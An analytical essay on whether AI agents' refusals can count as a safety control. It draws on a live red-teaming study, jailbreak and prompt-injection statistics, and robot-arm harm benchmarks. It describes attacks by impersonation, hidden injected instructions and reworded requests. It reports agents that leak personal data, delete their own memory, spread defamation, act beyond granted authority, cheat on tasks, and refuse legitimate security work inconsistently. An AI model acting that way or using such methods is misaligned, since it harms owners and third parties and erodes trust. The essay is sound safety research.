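# What failed attempts to make AI agents misbehave do and do not show

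## Five attempts that failed, and the study that published them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. A chatbot returns text to the user, but an agent can also send an email, delete a file, run a command on a computer or post to a website, and it can take many such steps without anyone approving each one. A bad answer from an agent can therefore do more harm. Instead of just getting a foolish paragraph, an outsider who talks an agent into something foolish may cause its owner to lose a mailbox.

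In live red-teaming, people or programs try to make a running agent misbehave in a working environment, rather than scoring a model's replies to a fixed list of prompts. Sometimes the agent does the harmful thing, but often it refuses, even when pressed. If testers set out to produce misbehaviour and observe none, they have a null result. People who build and deploy agents can use null results in a safety argument (also called a safety case), which is a structured case that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, with evidence behind each claim. It is unclear, though, which claims a null result supports.

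*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) illustrates the difficulty because it includes both failed and successful attempts on the same agents over the same few weeks. Twenty invited AI researchers tried to break six running agents that had real tools. Most of the paper describes how the agents broke, but five cases near the end, numbered 12 to 16, describe attempts that failed by the researchers' own account.

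### Six agents, twenty researchers, two weeks

Four of the agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a proprietary model from the American company Anthropic. OpenClaw, an open-source program, turned the models into agents by connecting them to messaging, long-term memory, a scheduler and computer tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine, which ran day and night and had 20 gigabytes of storage, as well as an email account and access to a Discord chat server. It could run any command at the command line, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite the files containing its own operating instructions.

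Each agent also had an owner, the person with authority over it (Jarvis's owner was a character the researchers made up). Everyone else was a non-owner, and much of the study is about what a non-owner could get an agent to do. After a warm-up in which the agents emailed greetings to members of the lab, the testing had no script. Over two weeks the researchers, all volunteers, tried impersonation, emotional pressure, hidden instructions and plain requests. Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that serious weaknesses exist and did not try to estimate how often the agents fail, which they could not have done with this design.

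Humans started most of what the agents did. The scheduler, which was meant to let the agents act on their own at set times, often failed until a software upgrade partway through the study. Even after the upgrade, the agents rarely used it unless an owner told them to. The study therefore provides evidence about how these agents respond to requests, but little about what they might do unprompted over months of work.

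OpenClaw's developers advise against letting untrusted people communicate directly with an agent. The revised version of *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, acknowledges that the researchers did not follow this advice and had also removed the program's default limits on tools. An owner who keeps the recommended settings would presumably be exposed to fewer of the successful attacks. But the missing safeguards make the agents' refusals more informative. Since there was little else to stop an agent from doing what a stranger asked, when it didn't comply, the model itself had usually declined.

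A refusal is the model itself declining a request. Two other things can look the same from outside, and both occurred in the study. Quinn repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error" when researchers raised politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of a Hong Kong newspaper owner. Shapira and colleagues traced these breaks to Moonshot's service, which cut Quinn off while it was composing an answer. And when a researcher asked Ash to delete an email, Ash at first did not, because nobody had installed a tool for deleting emails. A tester who recorded only whether the requested thing happened would count a provider's filter, a missing tool and a refusal as the same success. Shapira and colleagues use "refusal" only for observable behaviour and for what the agent reports about itself, without making any claim about an inner life.

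### The five cases

Of the five failed attempts, only Case 12 in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) comes with a count of the variations tried. A researcher tried to get an agent, identified as Ash on the project's home page, to publish a fraudulent system notice on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The notice contained hidden instructions that would have led other agents to give away their identifiers and spread a false alarm about lost data. Ash decoded the hidden text, described it as an attempt at data exfiltration, and declined. It also declined when the researcher put the instructions into a picture, claimed that the safety settings were off, or combined made-up administrator markings with role-play. Shapira and colleagues write that the agent's responses stayed consistent across more than 14 variations.

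Fourteen is the most quotable figure in the five cases, but what it counts is unclear. In the paper it comes at the end of the account of the administrator markings and the role-play, and seems to count only variations on that approach. On the home page it covers injection attempts of every kind. The difference matters because the researcher's aim changed during the attempts. By the time of the claims about safety settings, the researcher had stopped asking the agent to broadcast to other agents and was asking for instructions on starting a modern car without its key. If the number's position in the paper is right, most of the refusals concern restricted information, which testers also ask ordinary chatbots for. Only two approaches tested the question that gave the case its title, whether an agent would spread a malicious message to other agents. Fourteen variations tried by one person on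 one agent are also not fourteen independent trials, and even fourteen independent refusals would be consistent with a true failure rate of nearly one in five.

In case 13, a researcher emailed Ash to ask whether it was clever enough to send her a message that appeared to come from her own account. Ash refused, saying that forging a sender's address is the basis of phishing. She replied that this was a permitted experiment, that she wasn't impersonating anyone and that no one would be harmed, but Ash kept refusing. The paper gives no count beyond "several attempts".

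In case 14, a researcher told an agent called Jarvis that a bank account number in one of its owner's stored emails was wrong, and asked it to correct the number directly on the disk. Jarvis declined, citing ethical concerns and technical constraints. The researcher pointed out at some length that Jarvis had the means to make the change, since it shared storage with the mail software. Jarvis still declined, and replied that it would deal with emails only through the interface provided for them. This was therefore a refusal rather than an inability, and the request was not obviously wrong, since people do ask assistants to correct account numbers.

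These three cases look solid as far as they go, but Case 15 looks weaker because of how the agents reached their answer. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy. The researcher wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts and that the agents should ignore the impostor until the real Andy had recovered them. Both agents refused at once and identified the email as social engineering, an attempt to manipulate them by deceit. Doug even raised the possibility that it was a test. But to settle the matter, they asked Andy on Discord, and when the Discord account replied that it was still him, both treated the reply as proof.

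The email had listed the Discord account among those stolen, so a thief in control of it would have given the same reply. Shapira and colleagues call the check circular. They add that the agreement between the two agents, which both found reassuring, added nothing because both relied on the same account. When the researcher offered other ways of proving his identity, such as a photograph, the agents dismissed these too. Doug reasoned, fairly, that whoever makes a claim should not get to choose what counts as proof. But if the email had been true, Doug and Mira would have turned away their owner and gone on taking orders from the thief. They would have behaved the same way in either situation, and their behaviour was correct in the laboratory because the claim happened to be false. The case is therefore very weak evidence that the agents refuse impostors.

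In Case 16, the attempt failed with one agent and succeeded with another. A researcher asked Doug and Mira, separately and in parallel, to move a file for her. Doug refused. Mira moved the file and also showed her its directories. The two agents ran on the same model and had the same owner, but they had different machines and histories, and a language model's replies also vary by chance. If the lab had run only one of them, it would have recorded either a refusal or a stranger getting an agent to rearrange its owner's files just by asking, depending on which agent it ran.

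The case is on the list because of what happened next. When Andy reminded the agents to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent activity to a shared channel. Doug noticed the request in Mira's summary, warned that the researcher was following the same pattern with both of them, and called it social engineering. Mira agreed and said it would stop complying with such requests from her. The two programs did this without instruction, which is striking, and the first version of the paper presents it as a way agents might make one another more robust. For the revised version, Shapira and colleagues looked for the new policy in Mira's memory files and could not find it. An agent that doesn't write down a decision may not keep to it once it can no longer see the conversation. A log from the next day, 4 February, covers the same researcher and agents. By the end of that episode, she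 had disabled their owner's mail server, using little more than ordinary requests and emails.

### Refusals that gave way

In several of the study's successful attacks, the agent also refused, sometimes repeatedly, before complying. A tester who stopped at a refusal would have reported a failed attack.

Jarvis is the clearest example. The researchers had planted personal details in its owner's emails. When a researcher who was not the owner asked for the Social Security number in one email, Jarvis refused. When he asked it to forward the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number still in it, along with a bank account number and medical information. The refusal seems to have depended on the wording of the request, and it did not protect the data. This happened on 8 February. The next day, in case 14, Jarvis steadfastly refused to alter a bank account number for the same researcher, but that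 number was in an email he had already obtained.

Ash held out longer against people posing as its owner. Several researchers tried this and failed, and in one exchange Ash recognized the impersonation by itself and refused to continue. When a later attempt succeeded, Ash deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, took a new name and handed over administrative control. That attempt used essentially the same lie on the same model, and differed from the failed ones only in the circumstances in which Ash encountered the lie.

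Less than a week before this reversal, Ash had refused to do something very similar. On 5 and 6 February another researcher had berated it at length for publishing people's names without their consent. Ash deleted entries from its memory and agreed to leave the server, but it refused to delete its memory file altogether, even when a second agent sided with the researcher. Anyone reading the log at that point could reasonably have concluded that Ash would not destroy its memory under sustained pressure from several parties. Within days it had done so for a stranger whom it took for its owner. An agent arguably ought to obey its owner about its own files. But then Ash's earlier refusal depended on who seemed to be asking, which an outsider could manipulate, and not on a settled disposition against deletion.

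An account of a successful attack can omit the agent's refusals, as case 10 shows. A researcher gained lasting influence over Ash's behaviour, to the point where Ash removed people from the chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down. In the first version of the paper, Ash complies readily. In the revised version, Shapira and colleagues report that Ash refused roughly half the time, that the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal, sometimes using the refusal as a guide, and that Ash eventually complied every time.

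In case 12, the authors suggest that Ash responds to the meaning of a request and ignores its formatting and any claims of authority. That explanation fits the fake notices and the made-up administrator markings. It does not fit case 10, where the authors later say the response depended on how the researcher had phrased the instructions, or the impersonation, which relied only on a claim of authority. According to the logs, all three took place on 10 and 11 February. Case 12 tested whether an agent would spread harmful material to others, and Ash did so in other situations. It passed the compromised document from case 10 to another agent without being asked. On 19 February, at the request of a researcher again posing as its owner, it sent a false and defamatory accusation to its entire mailing list.

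The null results still stand. There is no record of anyone getting Ash to forge a sender's address or Jarvis to edit a stored email. But each result covers only one act and the approaches people thought to try. The reversals show that an agent that refuses one act may still comply with a similar one.

### What the authors claim, and what others made of it

Shapira and colleagues conclude very little from their failed attempts. They describe the experiments as simple case studies, without scale or diversity. "A failed attempt doesn't mean it can't happen", they write, noting that several people failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one of them succeeded. They explain that a single concrete counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, while demonstrating robustness typically takes extensive positive evidence. Their five null results, which vary in quality, do not meet that standard.

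They also disclose that they did not document every unsuccessful attempt, which may be their most damaging caveat for anyone who wants to calculate a failure rate. The five failures come from a larger number that nobody recorded, so comparing them with the eleven other cases does not give that rate. There was room for many more attempts than the paper describes. Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), a dashboard that the team built from the agents' logs, shows 335 sessions over 22 days for three of the six agents. Many of those sessions must have been routine and involved no attack.

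It can be hard to decide when an attempt has failed. In case 1, a researcher asked Ash to keep a secret, to see whether it would tell its owner. Ash disclosed that the secret existed but never what it was, which was close to a pass by the researchers' original standard. The researcher then asked Ash to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no way to do this, so with the researcher's approval it disabled its own email set-up, which its owner had gone to considerable trouble to install. The email remained in the mailbox on the provider's website. A day later Ash posted a public account of the episode as confirmation that it "can and will refuse harmful requests even from authority figures". If the test had covered only the secret, this case would have counted as a sixth success for the agent.

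The project's home page presents the five cases much more favourably. Shapira objects there that calling them failed experiments "inverts the finding", because in these cases "the agents got it right". The page lists six safety behaviours alongside ten vulnerabilities. The sixth safety behaviour is case 9, in which Doug taught Mira how to download research papers and nobody was attacking anything. The journal *Science* took a similar line in a news feature. Arnold (2026), in *A Young Agent Weeps Because He Caused Chaos in the Kitchen*, quotes its report that the agents "proved trustworthy in five of the tests" and went rogue in the other eleven, a tally that counts case 9 as misbehaviour. Northeastern University, where many of the team work, instead emphasised how little effort it took to manipulate the agents into leaking information and erasing what their owners had entrusted to them.

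The home page has a point. A study that reports only agents' failures gives a lopsided picture, and an owner has reason to want an agent that keeps refusing to forge an email, however the request is reframed. Still, "trustworthy" is a strong word for these results. One of the five tests includes an agent that did as the stranger asked, and another includes two agents that would have sided with a thief. In the other three, the agents behaved well on the days and against the approaches tested. A prospective owner would want to know whether they would do so again with a different, more patient person, and the study was not designed to answer that.

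Suppose a company wants to put an agent like Ash in charge of a mailbox and has a record of refusals like these. On one view, refusal can serve as a control, meaning a safeguard that the safety argument relies on and that has a stated probability of failure. The company may then write that the agent declines to forge senders, cite the trials, and say how often it expects the agent to slip. On the other view, refusal is only a screen. It reduces the number of harmful attempts that get through, which is useful, but the safety argument must hold even when the agent complies, for instance because the mailbox gives it no means of sending under another name. Both views are consistent with every fact in *Agents of Chaos*. They differ on what the company may claim after the agent has refused every attempt the testers made.

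## The case for counting refusal as a control

The company with the mailbox might defend the first view like this. Its agent declines to forge senders because the developer trained it to, outsiders have measured how often that training fails, and on several tests the failure rate is falling from one model to the next. The training doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the company knows how often it fails and can design the rest of the system to allow for those failures.

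Hardly anyone proposes to rely on refusal alone. OpenAI's account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release describes three layers of protection against cyber abuse: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen traffic across the whole system, and later detection of misuse. OpenAI says it also invested further in the model itself for Astra. Counting refusal as a control requires little more than treating it as one layer among several and giving it its own number in the calculation.

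At least one developer, xAI, has set a numerical limit. Its risk management framework requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). OpenAI has argued more broadly from its models' behavior. It concluded that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna met its alignment standard because both did better than their predecessors across its alignment evaluations, according to 鲍's article on their system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*.

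### Why the judgement falls to the model

The best argument for counting refusal as a control is that ordinary security permissions can't separate harmful uses of a command from legitimate ones. They only determine whether a program may send email at all. When Jarvis forwarded its owner's bank details to a stranger, it used the same command, mailbox and permission it would have used to send them to the owner's accountant. The forwarding was harmful because of who asked for it and what the email contained. The owner could have removed Jarvis's permission to forward email, but that would have made the assistant much less useful.

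The same problem arises in security work, where a tester and an attacker probing the same server may type identical commands. The difference is an agreement between two organisations, which often exists only as a paragraph of prose. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model that finds exploitable weaknesses in software, which OpenAI trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI also claims progress on this sort of judgement in general. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports safer responses than GPT-5.6 Sol gave, including in severe cases where the risk "emerges from the broader context rather than an explicit request".

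This argument is good, but it proves slightly less than its supporters need. Rules can capture some context. For example, an administrator can list the servers a tester may touch or the addresses an agent may send from. Where rules aren't enough, something able to read the situation must judge it, but that could be a second model reviewing the agent's actions. Supporters can reply that the agent usually sees more of the conversation than a reviewer does, and that a second model may well fall for the same tricks. Both points seem right, but the second makes it harder for supporters to justify multiplying failure probabilities, which assumes that the failures are independent.

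### What engineers ask of a protection layer

Chemical process safety engineers count a safeguard in a risk calculation only if it qualifies as an independent protection layer. The process safety glossary of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines this as a device, system or action that can stop a scenario from reaching its undesired consequence, and that is not adversely affected by the initiating event (whatever sets the scenario off, such as a pump failure) or by the action of any other protection layer. The glossary lists seven attributes that such a layer needs, including reliability, access security and management of change.

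The Petro Solutions, an engineering website, has a shorter list of tests for a protection layer that is easier to apply to an agent. The list includes specificity, independence, dependability and auditability. A layer is specific if it guards against a particular, named hazard, and auditable if people can regularly check that it works. Engineers express dependability as the probability of failure on demand, which is the probability that the layer will not work when it is needed. For example, a relief valve that sticks once in every hundred times the pressure rises has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01.

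These numbers then go into a layer of protection analysis. Dowell (2010), in *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?*, describes this as a simplified tool for deciding whether a plant has enough independent layers to meet an organisation's risk tolerance for one hazardous scenario. The engineer starts with how often the initiating event happens and, as AIChE sets out, combines that frequency with the layers' failure probabilities. In the simplest case this means multiplication:

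frequency of harm = frequency of initiating event × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2

### Two barriers and one deceptive message

Suppose a company's agent receives 1,000 messages a year meant to make it send email under someone else's name, and it wrongly complies with 1 in 100. The company adds a second model to review outgoing email, and this reviewer wrongly approves 1 in 100 of the forgeries it sees. If the two fail independently, both will fail on 1 in 10,000 messages, and the company can expect one forged email every ten years. Counting refusal as a control is attractive because two mediocre barriers can then combine into a good one.

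The multiplication is only correct if the reviewer is as reliable on the messages that fooled the agent as it is on forgeries in general. The probability that both fail is the probability that the agent fails, times the probability that the reviewer fails given that the agent has failed. Suppose the one message in a hundred that fools the agent tells a convincing story, in which a director has authorised an assistant to write in the director's name. The reviewer reads the same thread and believes the story too. It then fails whenever the agent does, so both fail together once in 100 demands, and ten forged emails go out each year. A tester who tried each barrier separately would still see it fail only once in 100 demands, and would miss the problem.

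| How often the reviewer fails once the agent has failed | Both fail | Forged emails per 1,000 hostile messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (independent) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 15 in 100 | about 1 in 670 | 1.5 |
| 50 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 5 |
| every time | 1 in 100 | 10 |

The two middle rows are based on reported figures. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on public contests in breaking agents, Zou reports that 15 to 50% of attacks also work on different models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analyses 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, also finds that successful attacks transfer readily. Neither source tested an agent paired with a reviewer, so the rows are only an illustration, but they suggest that the company's true risk could be 15 to 50 times what simple multiplication gives. Doug and Mira, who both relied on one Discord account,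 were an extreme case of the same problem.

Under the strict rule, the company gets no credit for a second barrier that is only partly independent. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* calls that pessimistic, since a partly dependent layer does reduce risk, but adds that assuming independence may be too optimistic. The company could test how independent the reviewer is by giving it the messages that got past the agent. It could also choose a different kind of barrier, such as a mail server that rejects every sender address except the company's own. The server doesn't interpret the message, so a more convincing story won't get past it, and multiplying its failure rate by the agent's is much easier to defend.

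The AIChE definition poses a harder problem because it also requires independence from the initiating event. A deceptive message both starts the scenario and is meant to disable the barrier, whereas a failed pump doesn't adapt to the relief valve. On a literal reading, then, refusal fails the test whatever other layers the company adds. People who count refusal as a control can answer that testers measure the failure rate under attack, so the number already includes the effect of the message. That answer is fair as long as future attackers resemble the testers, but it makes the case for refusal depend on the failure rate and how people have measured it.

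### The figures a holder can cite

The most convenient source is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that also runs contests in breaking models. Two of its benchmarks measure the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons will break a model's safeguards. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological weapons, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. A third benchmark, which involves no attacker, measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Scores ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

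Gray Swan's contests also give a per-attempt rate. In one that ran from 16 to 27 November, the hardest of 24 models to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, was broken on 0.3% of attempts, and the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, on 11.4%. Because the rates differ nearly fortyfold, anyone making a claim about refusal has to name the model. They also have to define an attempt. In its contest totals, Gray Swan counts every user message as an attempt and finds 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million messages, or 2.8%. If a contestant breaks a model with the twentieth message of a conversation, the success rate is 5% by message, but the campaign has fully succeeded, which is what matters to a company worried about forged emails.

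Those totals also help in judging how much one tester's failure shows. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 contestants ever produced a break. The other three-quarters could each have reported a null result, though many presumably gave up early.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index is newer and measures something else. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, combines five evaluations into a score that rewards a model both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Rewarding both is sensible, because otherwise a model that refused everything would score highest. But models with the same score can have different failure rates. If refusals counted double, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would tie with a model that refused 94% and answered 90%, although the second would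 let through six times as many harmful requests. A safety argument should therefore use the refusal rate, which Artificial Analysis also charts separately.

Even the refusal rate needs careful interpretation, because Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own services, where the provider's filters may account for some refusals, but tests open-weight models without such filters. It has also left malicious tool calls for a later version and for now omits areas such as data privacy where context plays a large role. These choices are reasonable for a first release, but they exclude the judgements for which people who count refusal as a control say the model is indispensable.

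For an agent that reads other people's email, the relevant figures are those for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. NIST, the American standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in a public competition that between 0.5% and 8.5% of such attempts succeeded, depending on which of 13 models was the target. Developers now publish their own rates. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) contrasts that score with the 99.99% that OpenAI reported for the same model against direct attacks. The failure rates are therefore about 1 in 35 for indirect attacks and 1 in 10,000 for direct ones, and quoting only the second for an agent that reads email would badly mislead people.

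Attack success rates seem to be falling for Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers given 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, and that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. OpenAI's record is more mixed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna. The scores that 鲍 reports for their successors imply rates of 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol and 4.20% for GPT-6 Luna. Sol therefore improved and Luna got worse, if OpenAI used the same test both times.

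OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company built to find weaknesses in its models and make them more robust. If OpenAI uses the same attacker to train a model and to test it, as it appears to, the resulting rate measures how well the model resists an attacker it was trained against.

### Which tests refusal passes

Refusal can pass the test of specificity if the company names the act the agent refuses. It could claim, for example, that "the agent does not send email under another person's name at a stranger's request", but "the agent is safe" is too vague because it names no hazard. GPT-6 Sol failed on 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones, and in a test of whether it heeds system warnings it got round the restrictions 28% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, according to 鲍. OpenAI cautions that this last test left out system-level controls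 and that models sometimes mistook the test's obstacles for an attack. Still, one model's failure rates can evidently differ by orders of magnitude, so a company can't use the lowest one as evidence about a different hazard.

Refusal does well on auditability, perhaps better than a relief valve. Testing a valve on a working plant is a nuisance, but anyone with access to a model can send it thousands of requests, and outsiders already do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measured what it would cost to get four models to assist reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each broke for under $300. This outside audit was useful because Grok's maker, the company with the 1-in-20 threshold, uses an internal benchmark to check whether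 it meets that threshold.

Developers' disclosures are uneven. VentureBeat compared developers' system cards in early 2026 and found that OpenAI's for GPT-5.2 did not separate attack rates by the kind of environment an agent works in, and that Google's for Gemini 3 listed improvements over earlier models without absolute rates. An audit also goes out of date when the model changes, which is why the engineers' longer list includes management of change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's disclosure that it adjusted how those models refuse high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse, so a company that measured refusal on GPT-6 would have to measure it again on GPT-6.2.

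Refusal does not yet have a known probability of failure on demand, but with better data it might. The rate depends on the attacker as well as the agent. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, just over 60,000 of the 1.8 million attacks succeeded, or about 3%. When the researchers built a benchmark from the contest's data, its attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time on every agent they tested. The company would need a rate per campaign for its own named hazard, in its own set-up, against the kind of people likely to write to it. It could collect one, and the rate might be low and stable for ordinary spam and clumsy fraud, but there is probably no single rate for a determined attacker.

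The developers concede much of this. OpenAI acknowledges that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so a high score on them now reveals little. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognising or suspecting a test) than GPT-6 Astra did. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, on cyber-related coding tests, the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. That doesn't rule out counting refusal as a control, because engineers rely every day on valves that sometimes stick. But engineers know roughly how often the valves stick, and models, unlike valves, face people trying to persuade them to misbehave.

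## The case for treating refusal as a screen

Nobody can yet say how often an agent will give in to a determined stranger, but the company with the mailbox can find out what happens when it does. The case for treating refusal as a screen starts from this difference. If the mail server rejects messages with forged senders, the company doesn't need to estimate how persuasive strangers are. Refusal still keeps most hostile requests from reaching the server and saves staff from investigating them, but the argument that the system is safe doesn't depend on refusal.

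### What happens to the other 200

Suppose the agent receives 10,000 harmful requests in a year and refuses 98% of them. The other 200 reach the next layer of defense. How much harm they cause depends on how well that layer works, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

| What stands behind the agent | Harmful outcomes if it refuses 98% | Harmful outcomes if it refuses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 10,000 |
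| A reviewer that misses 15 in 100 | 30 | 1,500 |
| A server rule that misses 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 10 |
| No means of carrying out the act | 0 | 0 |

A company that counts refusal as a control relies on the figures in the middle column. One that treats refusal as a screen must be able to tolerate those in the right-hand column. With the server rule, for example, a company that could tolerate ten forged emails a year can deploy the agent without knowing its refusal rate. Refusals might reduce the ten to one every five years, but the company doesn't depend on that reduction. If it could not tolerate ten, it is relying on refusal, even if it calls refusal a screen.

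The right-hand column also stays the same when the model changes. If an update lowers the refusal rate from 98% to 90%, five times as many requests get through, and the number of forgeries in the middle column also rises fivefold.

The table is probably too kind to the reviewer, since requests that have already fooled one language model may well fool another.

### A refusal that came and went

Refusal can also change for reasons unrelated to the request. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company used Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to look for security flaws in more than fifty of its own code repositories. The version Cloudflare received lacked the additional safeguards of generally available models, so any refusals came from the model itself.

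On one project, Mythos Preview at first refused to look for vulnerabilities. It later agreed to the identical task, although the code was no different and only an unrelated part of the project's set-up had changed. In another case it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a program demonstrating them, and it gave a different answer when Cloudflare's staff framed the request differently. Identical requests could also produce different outcomes from one run to the next. Cloudflare concluded that such refusals are real but not "consistent enough to serve as a complete safety boundary on their own", and that any capable cyber model on general release needs further safeguards.

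This account is anecdotal and gives no counts. Cloudflare was examining its own code, so the requests were legitimate and the refusals were arguably mistakes. A model may well be less consistent on borderline requests like these than on requests to help with an obvious crime. Cloudflare also says its products apply the kind of outer defence it recommends. Hardly anyone on the control side would call refusal a *complete* boundary.

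The unrelated change is harder for them to explain away. Management of change requires the company to retest refusal after every relevant change. To do that, the company would need to know which changes are relevant, and it is hard to see how anyone would have identified this one.

### Harmful text and harmful action

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that developers are using refusal for a purpose it doesn't suit. They say refusal works for harmful text because the harm is in the text. Disinformation, for example, is equally harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn from labelled examples what to withhold, and withholding it prevents the harm.

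The safety of an action, by contrast, cannot be judged from the command alone. Li and Zhao give the example of a command to delete user 7731, which is harmless as a string of characters. Whether it does harm depends on whether the user gave the agent authority to delete accounts, and on whether the instruction came from the user or from a document the agent read. Li and Zhao write auth(a) for the authority that an action *a* exercises and A for the authority the user granted. The action oversteps when auth(a) is not contained in A. Neither A nor the source of the instruction appears in the command.

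Li and Zhao add that refusal is too blunt, because an agent tidying a folder should usually do the job, but with access to that folder only. If one agent uses a tool limited to the folder and another uses one that reaches the whole account, a test that records only refusals will score them the same. Li and Zhao would therefore use a mechanism outside the model to check every action before it happens and enforce least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the authority its task needs.

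A model trained to reject planted instructions obeyed a planted instruction to delete in 78% of such attacks, although the same model without the training refused. On a benchmark with no attacker, the agent used only the authority it needed in fewer than 15% of requests. This evidence comes from the authors' own earlier studies, and the deletion result concerns one kind of defensive training, not refusal in general.

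Li and Zhao also go too far when they conclude that training cannot make a model's actions safe. The command a model issues may omit the user's grant of authority, but the model reads much more than that command, and a company can write the grant into the agent's instructions. The untrained model that refused the deletion must have responded to something it read. A narrower version of their argument is sound. An agent can read that Andy is its owner, but it can't tell from the words of a message whether Andy wrote it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash handed over administrative control because it couldn't make this distinction. A system that authenticates senders can check who wrote a message.

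Experiments show that a model can refuse a request in words and still carry it out. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models, including the one behind Ash, with simulated tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. Every model sometimes declined in its reply while making the forbidden tool call. Across 17,420 scored runs, there were 219 such cases even when the instructions had told the model to verify authorisation before calling any tool. The scoring is strict, since a model that fetched confidential records and then declined to show them would count. Blocking forbidden calls from outside the model reduced leaks of personal information in all six models, but they kept attempting those calls at the same rate.

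In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) took requests that a model had refused in chat and gave it matching requests with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the matching requests led to an unsafe tool call. The model with the lowest figure, Command R 7B, called a tool for 11% of all harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe, so its low figure seems to come mainly from rarely acting. The five models tested were all open and of modest size, and the leading proprietary models may do better. Still, a company shouldn't cite a refusal rate from chat as evidence of how an agent will behave.

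### Twenty-two refusals in 300 runs

The most vivid results come from tests with robot arms. In September 2026 Robocurve, a public benefit corporation that measures how well AI systems perform physical tasks, published the RoboHarm benchmark. Three models each controlled a pair of real robot arms and received five hazardous instructions 20 times each, for a total of 300 runs. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports that the researchers gave the instructions directly, without jailbreaks or manipulative prompts.

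*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the models explicitly refused on safety grounds 22 times. Twenty of those refusals came from Claude Fable 5.1 on a single task, stabbing a baby doll, which it refused every time. It refused none of its other 80 runs, in which the danger came from pressure, electricity, a battery or chemicals. A tester who used only the doll task would have seen Fable refuse every time, and the company might then have trusted it around electrical appliances.

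GPT-6 Astra accounted for the other two refusals. It attempted 97 of its 100 runs and completed 60, and 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026) reports that it went for the doll in 19 runs out of 20. The third model, MolmoAct2, turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. It completed only six tasks, but it could not refuse in words, and much of its apparent restraint was clumsiness. Fable, too, completed only 34 of the 80 tasks it attempted. Such failures prevent harm for now, but they should become rarer as models get better at controlling robots.

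RoboHarm is small, with five scenes and one wording for each instruction. Popular AI points out that the surviving records don't fully establish whether every appliance had power or what was in every container, so the trials are better evidence of what the models would attempt than of how much damage they would have done. Some instructions also relied on the model to notice the hazard. In the chemical task, the model had to read the labels on two containers and realise that their contents should not go into the same cup. A model that missed this didn't knowingly do harm, but it also had no reason to refuse.

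Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found the same weakness in simulation. Five recent Claude models nearly always behaved well when they read about everyday situations, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to bring out failures, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in a home.

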